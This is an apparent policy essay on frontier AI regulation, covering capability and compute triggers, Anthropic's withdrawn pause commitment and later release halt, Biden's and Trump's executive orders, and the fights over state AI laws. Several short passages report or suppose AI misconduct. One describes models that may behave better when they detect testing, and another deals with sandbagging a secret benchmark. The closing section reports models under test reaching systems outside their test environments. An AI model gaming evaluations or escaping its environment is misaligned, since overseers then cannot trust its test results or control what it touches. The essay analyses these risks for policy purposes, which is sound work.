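Anthropic's proposal is one way to turn such a result into an enforceable duty. An independent evaluator gets access to the model and the developer's unredacted risk report, then publishes a review. If the developer or the evaluator finds that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, that finding counts as a violation. The agency can then seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. In extreme cases, it can seek limits on a model already in use.

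To prevent abuse, policymakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. In the example, the agency could then act only if the developer or the evaluator decided that six successes in 100 amounted to a significant risk, so choosing the evaluator would matter almost as much as writing the law.

### What should set off the duty

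Capability is the most direct trigger, but existing laws mostly use training computation and company size.

| Trigger | When the developer knows | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training starts | Easy to measure | Indicates danger only roughly, and ages as training becomes more efficient |
| Measured capability | After testing | Follows the danger itself | Tests can be slow, costly and ambiguous |
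| Company size | From its accounts | Covers a developer's whole operation, including unreleased models | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53 and President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth of that after just over two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

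Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This approach makes sense for dangers that arise inside a company, such as the theft of weights or an AI agent misbehaving before release. It works less well if a small firm can cheaply reproduce what a large one has done.

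Anthropic's proposal would combine two triggers, covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products yet, which SB 53's revenue test alone would not. Anthropic also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

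The triggers can also be used at different stages. Computation and company size are good enough for deciding who must run the tests, because a mistake only leads to some unnecessary testing. Capability is a better basis for deciding whether a developer must hold back a model.

### Starting light and tightening later

Legislators who can't agree on a trigger can begin with duties that need no threshold of danger. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about the bill and still did, but they jointly proposed four measures:

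- Developers would tell the public when a model in development first showed a major new capability, without revealing how they had achieved it.
- They would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
- They would publish safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed.
- Employees who reported violations or extreme risks would have legal protection.

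Ball and Kokotajlo thought transparency had less downside than other rules and was more likely to win wide support. They also argued that the public could not sensibly decide what to regulate without knowing what companies were building. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases, which makes the proposal easier to pass but also lets a company publish a weak argument and release its model anyway.

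Anthropic's recommendations have moved from transparency to stricter rules. Its *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* presented disclosure as a way to find out whether further regulation was warranted. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer sufficient and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. California's and New York's frontier laws require transparency, but neither gives the state power to block a model because it is dangerous.

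In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues consider how specific early safety requirements should be and who should specify them. They cover nine safety practices, including model testing and the security of weights. A principle might say that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test by a particular method. Rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles under close supervision and probably moving towards rules over time.

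Principles-based regulation requires expert supervision, because a regulator without expert staff can't tell whether a developer's idea of "safe" is reasonable. Such a regulator may still be able to check whether the developer ran a required test. Starting with principles therefore requires regulatory capacity earlier than starting with simple rules does.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that developers should handle risk management as they handle products, by quickly releasing a rough version, finding its problems and revising it. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk partly because they look at a limited set of accidents. AI risks are broader and vaguer, and the most worrying ones involve models that don't exist yet, so it could take decades to reach a similar standard.

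Karnofsky accepts that governments can't do this as easily, because every change to a statute brings a new political battle. The essay suggests laws that make companies publish their risk practices and undergo audits but leave the details to them. It also suggests government institutes with limited powers, and guidance for courts on lawsuits over AI harms. Karnofsky discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies do gain from writing the details themselves, though Karnofsky's ties don't make the argument wrong.

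### Tests that miss and thresholds that age

A model can have a dangerous capability that testers don't find. It may do much better with a different prompt, further training or extra tools, all of which a determined user might try later. Karnofsky recommends using skilled testers and leaving a margin, so that the duty begins when a model gets near the threshold. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers to similar questions.

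Better tests may take too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they more than triple during a six-month trial.

Capability thresholds can also become outdated. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines triggers people might have written in 2020, such as a model that appears to deceive or to fake good behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met these conditions, and that companies should pause. People may have become complacent, or the triggers may have been bad ones. Karnofsky warned that many tests and safeguards from 2024 could look ill-conceived after a year or two.

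Some models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. Volkswagen deliberately sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. A model could learn similar behaviour during training without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep showing that its models won't carry out serious sabotage, but can't guarantee it, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Monitoring and incident reports after release partly address this problem because they record what models do in real use.

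### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment

A trigger is also useless if the people bound by it can cancel it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and release if a model reached a dangerous capability before adequate safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI.

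The policy changed what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards, mainly to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. When it wasn't sure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

- If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.
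- The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected, so Anthropic could not use them to make a strong case for action by other companies and governments.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and safety had gained little traction at the federal level.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

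Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet had to pause while others went ahead, but it withdrew its commitment to pause because that situation looked likely. It kept its existing safeguards and promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Chris Painter of METR was more sympathetic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes his view that Anthropic needed to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

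Williams and Freund point out that the commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 version had one for an extreme emergency, and a later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. On balance, they prefer honesty about limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

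Karnofsky led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy. It shows the drawback of the quick revisions he had recommended, because a company that can easily improve a policy can weaken it just as easily. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

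After the February change, Mowshowitz had reported that many people expected no safety effort that would much interfere with Anthropic's business plans. A halt to releases seems to interfere more than they expected, although Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. But Anthropic chose when to pause and can choose when to end the pause, so other people can't base plans on it as they could on a legal duty.

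*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that would include testing, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A trigger written into law would weaken Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its commitment, because domestic competitors would have to meet the same conditions, though developers abroad might still escape them. Legislators can also weaken or postpone a duty, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules, but they have to change the law to do so, and until then the duty applies to every developer it covers.

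## What a US president can do alone, and the orders of 2023 to 2025

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. Presidents had made most federal AI policy, mainly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. An order needs no vote and can take effect the day the president signs it, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. It can also only direct agencies to use powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given them. In 1952, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because no law authorised the seizure.

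### The instruments and how they end

A president who wants to change how AI companies behave has six main instruments.

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to agencies | Agencies, and companies only where a law already gives an agency power over them | A new order |
| Purchasing rules | Companies that want to sell to the government | A new order or memo, or a slower formal process for the main purchasing regulations |
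| Defense Production Act | Developers, including those that sell nothing to the government | The president stops using it, or Congress lets it expire |
| Export controls | Companies that send chips or other controlled technology abroad | The Commerce Department changes its rules |
| Voluntary agreements | Companies that sign | A company stops complying |
| Standards | Companies that choose to follow them, or whose contracts require it | The agency rewrites them |

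The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the most direct authority over AI developers. It lets the president demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Congress did not write it as a safety law, and it gives the president no clear power to stop a company from releasing an AI model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main standards body, is part of the Commerce Department and publishes a voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

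Executive policies can last for decades or only a few months. In 1965 President Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment, and his successors kept the order for almost 60 years, until President Trump revoked it on the second day of his second term. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule limiting exports of AI chips and of the weights of the most advanced models. That May, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule.

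An agency can make a policy more durable by turning it into a formal regulation. The agency normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments, and a later administration has to go through the same steps to repeal the regulation. But these steps take away much of the speed that makes executive action attractive. Biden's Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule for frontier developers in September 2024, more than ten months after the order that called for reports, and had not finished it when Biden left office.

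### What Biden ordered in 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023. It covered both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, but used stronger instruments for catastrophic risk.

| Part of the order | Main measures | New duties on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security (section 4) | Reports on large training runs, work on weapons risks, screening of DNA orders, research on labelling AI content | Reports from frontier developers and owners of very large computing clusters |
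| Innovation and competition (5) | Visas, computing power for researchers, help for small businesses | None |
| Workers (6) | Reports on job losses, best practices for employers | None |
| Civil rights (7) | Report on criminal justice, guidance on hiring and housing | None |
| Consumers, patients and students (8) | Health task force, encouragement to regulators | None |
| Privacy (9) | Review of personal data that agencies buy, research on privacy technology | None |
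| Government use (10) | Chief AI officers, rules for agencies' own AI, hiring of specialists | Conditions on some suppliers |
| International work (11) | Cooperation on standards | None |

Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

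The 10²⁶ threshold was higher than outside estimates for any model released by then, so the duty worked much like a trigger rule. But the only duty Biden attached to the threshold was reporting. A developer whose tests showed that a model could help make a weapon had to report the result but could still release the model.

The order used federal research funding, as well as reports, to address biological risk. Some companies make DNA to order, and an attacker might use them to obtain part of a pathogen. Biden told his science office to write a framework for screening these orders and customers. Agencies that fund biology research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it, which put pressure on suppliers without a new law.

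The order's sections on near-term harms mostly asked agencies to explain existing law. The Labor Department had to publish guidance on discrimination in hiring by federal contractors that use AI, and the housing department on discrimination by software that screens tenants. The order could only encourage independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to consider using their powers, because presidents have traditionally had less control over them. The order gave no new rights to an older applicant rejected by hiring software, though the 1967 law against age discrimination still applied.

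### How much of it agencies finished

*By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counted 150 requirements in the order. Twenty-three of them, or 15 percent, concerned safety standards and testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The largest single topics were hiring AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements, and civil rights. The counts are a poor measure of importance, since convening a meeting of civil rights officials and making developers report their test results each count as one requirement.

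The deadlines show more clearly what the administration considered urgent. Ninety percent of the requirements in the safety section had a deadline, compared with 64 percent for civil rights and 50 percent for workers and for privacy. Stanford's researchers had found that agencies carried out tasks with deadlines from earlier AI orders considerably more often than those without, or at least left more public evidence of doing so. They also suggested that the tight schedule might reflect an effort to finish as much as possible before a new president could revoke the order.

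Three months after the order, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that agencies had completed every 90-day task. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm only 11 of the 21. The gap had narrowed by 180 days, when Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed that 49 of 69 tasks were complete, found another 11 in progress, and had no conclusive evidence on the remaining nine.

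On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than 100 actions, all on schedule. Stanford looked for evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets, so some tasks it could not confirm may have been finished, and some of the security work may have been secret. Even by Stanford's stricter count, agencies carried out 54 of the 150 requirements within about six months, which is very fast compared with the AI statutes in Europe and the American states.

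The near-term side produced mostly documents. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) listed the Justice Department's report on AI in criminal justice, the guidance for contractors, and a health department program to record clinical errors that AI causes. These may have helped officials and companies understand their duties, but the completion figures measure only whether tasks such as a report on discrimination were finished, which is much easier than reducing discrimination.

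### Promises from companies and a memo on national security

Before signing the order, Biden obtained voluntary commitments directly from AI companies. Fifteen companies made them in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to test models for security risks before release, protect unreleased weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and research bias and privacy, so the commitments covered both agendas. The companies could agree within months because they faced no fixed penalty for breaking their promises. A later president had nothing to revoke, but also had few ways to enforce the commitments.

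In October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). It made the AI Safety Institute, a new office within NIST, the government's main contact for developers who agreed to have their models tested. The institute was to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own. The Energy Department kept responsibility for nuclear risks. The tests were also to cover discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression "as appropriate", which gave officials considerable discretion to omit them.

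### What ended on January 20, 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He did not revoke the national security memorandum. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything done under Biden's order, undo whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI, and write a new plan within 180 days.

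Revoking an order ends continuing duties but can't undo finished work. Developers no longer had to report large training runs, and agencies stopped work on unfinished tasks. Their completed reports remained available, and the agencies kept the skills of the people they had hired and trained for as long as those people stayed. This helped preserve the safety section's work, because most of its tasks had a date and a definite product. More of the civil rights and privacy requirements involved continuing work, which had to stop unless it had another legal basis.

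The model of delay used earlier can be used to estimate the value of a short-lived rule. Suppose the reporting duty had been a full safety rule, in force from 90 days after the order was issued until the order was revoked (year 0.25 to year 1.23). A law with the 1.9-year lead time of California's SB 53 would start later but stay in force. If the median time until catastrophe is two years, there is a 26 percent chance that catastrophe happens while the order is in force and a 52 percent chance that it happens after the law has started. The order is more likely than the law to be in force when catastrophe happens only if the median is below about 1.3 years.

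A president can use an order to provide some protection while Congress works on a law, and the information the order produces can improve that law. Congress never passed a law to take over the reporting duty in Biden's order, so the protection ended when he left office.

### What Trump's AI Action Plan kept

The White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan condemned Biden's order as the start of an "onerous regulatory regime" but kept much of the work on frontier models.

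The AI Safety Institute had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The plan made CAISI the lead agency for working with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also recommended hiring leading AI researchers into government and preparing for AI failures that affect critical services.

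Trump's officials wanted to go further than Biden on DNA screening. Under the 2023 order, a supplier could simply attest that it followed the screening framework. The plan recommended requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers with robust screening, enforcing that requirement instead of relying on attestations, and helping suppliers share data about suspicious customers. This is a rare case in which a new administration proposed tightening its predecessor's AI rules, but the recommendations won't change how orders are screened until an agency acts on them.

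The plan also called for research relevant to catastrophic accidents, on interpretability (how models arrive at their outputs) and on keeping AI systems under control. But the list of dangers for CAISI to test focused on misuse and foreign threats, and did not name loss of control. Biden's earlier reporting rule had asked developers about models that could copy themselves, and the 2024 memorandum had included systems acting on their own.

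The plan was much less favorable to efforts against discrimination. It directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its guide to AI risks. It recommended that agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure their legal theories did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

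Other near-term concerns remained in a different form. For workers, the plan emphasised retraining and research on how AI affects jobs; Biden had also asked for guidance on surveillance and pay. The plan supported better ways to detect deepfakes offered as evidence in court. Trump had already signed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent. Because the Act is a statute, a later president can't revoke it.

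### The order against state AI laws

The plan recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but without interfering with states' right to pass "prudent laws". Trump took a harder line less than five months later, on December 11, 2025, when he signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which objected to 50 different sets of state rules and called for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

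Replacing state law with federal law is known as preemption, and Congress had already refused to do it for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump told agencies to look for other ways to do it:

- The attorney general would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
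- The Commerce Department would publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on that list would lose access to unspent money from a $42 billion broadband program, as far as federal law allowed.
- Agencies would consider making other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them while it received the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones.
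- The FTC would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

The order threatened state laws on both agendas. Its objection to laws that make AI models alter their outputs was aimed at discrimination rules like Colorado's. But it also told Commerce to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and a national reporting standard could displace the frontier laws of California and New York. Those laws consist mainly of disclosure duties, so losing those duties would remove most of what the states had done about catastrophic risk.

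Trump also told two advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The draft could not override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most aspects of data centres, or how states buy and use AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one.

The legal basis was uncertain. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected the attempt to face legal hurdles that made its full effect hard to predict. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but not one that conflicts only with a president's policy. Conditions on grants also generally need support from Congress, which did not mention AI laws when it created the broadband program.

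### What the lawsuits and funding threats achieved

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 discrimination act. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) described this as the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law. The department challenged, among other things, the act's exemption for AI used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. It argued that the exemption let companies treat people differently by characteristics such as race without the justification the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

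After the department joined the lawsuit, Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Eighteen days after the intervention, the state legislature finished replacing the act with a much weaker one. Federal pressure may have contributed, but legislators had already postponed the act once and were facing wider complaints about overregulation. No court had yet ruled on the department's arguments, so the case gave the administration no precedent to use against other states.

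The administration kept attacking the repealed act, singling it out in a federal proposal in July (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). As of October, enforcement remained suspended and the replacement was due to take effect in January 2027 (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

In Minnesota the administration has had less success. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of xAI's challenge to the state's ban on AI "nudification". The ban protects children as well as adults, so the filing shows that the exemption for child safety does little to restrain the department's lawyers. In September the court refused to suspend the ban, and xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Until a court rules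 otherwise, the state can seek $500,000 per violation.

The threat to withhold broadband money has been harder to carry out. The Commerce Department's list of onerous laws and a notice linking the money to states' AI laws were both due on March 11, 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). At the end of June, about $20 billion was still on hold. Arielle Roth, who runs the broadband program, told a House subcommittee there was "no final decision" on the notice, Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. Doris Matsui, a Democrat from California, objected that Congress had never made the money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

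By then Roth's agency had approved every state's plan for the main part of the program except California's and Illinois's. A California representative suggested that politics was responsible, and Roth denied it. The delay to the remaining $20 billion affected states across the country, so it was a poor way to punish particular states for their AI laws.

In September NTIA said it would take applications for unused money to connect places that earlier rounds had missed (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). But states would have to wait for further guidance (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026), and they were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

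Six months after the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that states were still passing AI laws and were regulating more, with rules on children's use of chatbots, AI in the workplace and the prevention of catastrophes. The new bills were narrower than earlier attempts, which Levy attributes to governors who had blocked broad bills as too hard on the industry. A threat can still discourage legislators even if no one carries it out, and counting the laws that passed doesn't show how many bills legislators weakened or never introduced.

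### Which agenda survived better

Measures against catastrophic misuse survived the change of president better than measures against discrimination did, though outcomes varied within both near-term harms and catastrophic risk.

| Measure under Biden | Agenda | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs | Catastrophic risk | Ended |
| Voluntary testing of frontier models | Catastrophic risk | Kept under CAISI |
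| Screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic risk | Action Plan recommended stricter enforcement |
| Guidance on discrimination | Near-term harms | Administration opposed the policy behind it |
| Work against fake intimate images | Near-term harms | Strengthened by the Take It Down Act |
| Guidance on workers' conditions | Near-term harms | Emphasis moved to retraining and research on jobs |

Voluntary testing survived partly because developers lost nothing by continuing to cooperate with CAISI and could gain from government weapons expertise that they lacked. The reporting duty, the strongest measure against catastrophic risk in Biden's order, disappeared. But the burden on developers can't be the whole explanation, because screening DNA orders is compulsory for federally funded researchers and Trump's officials wanted to make it stricter. The reporting duty was also a fairly light burden, since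 the Commerce Department expected its proposed permanent rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

The subject of each measure explains more about whether it survived, because the surviving measures were mostly ones the new president already wanted. Trump's officials regarded weapons and cyberattacks as questions of national security, and they had their own reasons to want tests, including competition with China. They regarded rules on algorithmic discrimination as an attempt to impose an ideology. Fake intimate images are as much a near-term harm as biased hiring, but action against them had support from both parties and from the president's wife.

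This counts against the argument that near-term rules should come first because they are more tractable. Biden's guidance on discrimination was easy to adopt, and agencies could finish it within a year, but it did not attract supporters strong enough to protect it under Trump. It also did not protect the frontier measures in the same order. The 2024 memorandum had assigned tests for both discrimination and weapons risks to a single institute, and the institute's work on weapons continued without much help from its work on discrimination.

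This record also fits poorly with the claim that Biden's order failed because it covered too much. Trump revoked the whole order, but within six months his own plan had revived the testing and biosecurity work. Combining the two agendas may have interrupted that work but didn't end it. The reporting duty did not return, even though it belonged to the narrowest and most security-focused part of the order.

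One change of president is limited evidence, because a successor with different priorities might have kept the civil rights work and dropped the weapons tests. The near-term agenda also depended less on the order, since workers can still sue under discrimination laws that Congress passed decades ago and no president can revoke. A developer that stopped sending its models to CAISI in 2025, however, would have broken no federal law.

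## US executive action in 2026

Testing of frontier models was still voluntary in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

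No federal law required Anthropic to show the model to the government first. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or make the test results public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress. After Mythos, the government reached further testing agreements with developers, which were also voluntary.

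The administration's next step tests the argument for starting with near-term rules. The administration had turned against Biden's policy on discrimination, and since December 2025 it had been trying to override state AI laws, so it had not prepared for catastrophic risk by regulating present harms. If a government needs practice with near-term rules before it can deal with frontier models, this one should have struggled to respond, but it produced an executive order in about two months.

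### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed the final version on June 2. BGR calls it scaled back, while *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22. Both descriptions can be right, because one small edit cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30.

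Section 2 of the order covers defence against AI-assisted hacking. Agencies had 30 days to make the security of federal computer systems a priority. They also had to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. When several companies scan the same software with AI, they may duplicate each other's work or reveal a flaw before a hospital has installed the fix. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, confirm the flaws and decide which to patch first.

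The order also called for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for it in the 2027 budget.

The part on frontier models is Section 3. As set out in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works in five steps:

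1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
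4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that the operators of important systems can strengthen their defences early.

The order has most parts of a trigger rule: a capability, a test and an official who decides. But it doesn't require developers to do anything when a model crosses the threshold. Biden's 2023 order did impose a compulsory duty, though with a cruder trigger.

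The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave its partners a 60-day head start, the government could have a model for 90 days before general release. The order doesn't address a developer that releases a model to everyone at once.

Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only this section of the order, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. A later president could revoke it, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. The clause also gave up little, because no statute clearly lets a president license AI models by order, and its main value was as a promise to the industry.

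That promise looks less firm given that, by early July, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider the order in light of such measures. The order contains no power to suspend a model, so the administration must have relied on some other authority or pressure. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model now have to consider that officials might do more than offer advice if the results alarm them. Some may cooperate more to avoid a surprise later, while others may decide not to volunteer their models.

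Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking, identity fraud or wire fraud. This is the order's main contribution to reducing near-term harms, and it relies on criminal laws that predate chatbots.

### What the order left out

The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would stay below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking. The order also has no process for chemical or nuclear weapons, or for models that evade their developers' control, and the NSA could not designate a model because of any of these risks. Trump's 2025 plan had asked CAISI, the testing centre within NIST, to examine frontier models for weapons risks, so the omission doesn't mean the government had stopped looking for them.

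Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's 2025 plan had both given the central role in this work to the government's civilian testers at NIST. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, designed the framework, and NIST was only one of the bodies they had to consult. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

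This also helps explain how the government moved so fast, since the NSA and CISA already employed people who understood hacking. White House officials in 2016 argued that work on present security problems would prepare a government for worse ones, and here it plausibly did. Nothing suggests that experience with discrimination or deepfakes helped.

Agencies finished the framework in August, about four months after the Mythos announcement, whereas California's frontier law had taken 1.9 years. Four months was still slow by the industry's standards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The announcement came on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and before the framework for reviewing such a model existed.

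The government did not publish the framework. Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA most. Those reasons apply much less to the general terms, such as what happens when a review finds a serious problem. In July, the Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or that the review might be too short to find the danger. Outsiders cannot easily check for these gaps while the framework is unpublished.

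### The summer's incidents and the Accord

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access by the end of September, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The June order was poorly suited to these incidents. It treats hacking ability as something a criminal or foreign state might misuse, but in these cases nobody had intended the models to enter the systems they did. Prosecutors could do little, because hacking and fraud laws generally require a person who acted knowingly. Early access to finished models would not have helped much either, because these models were still in testing.

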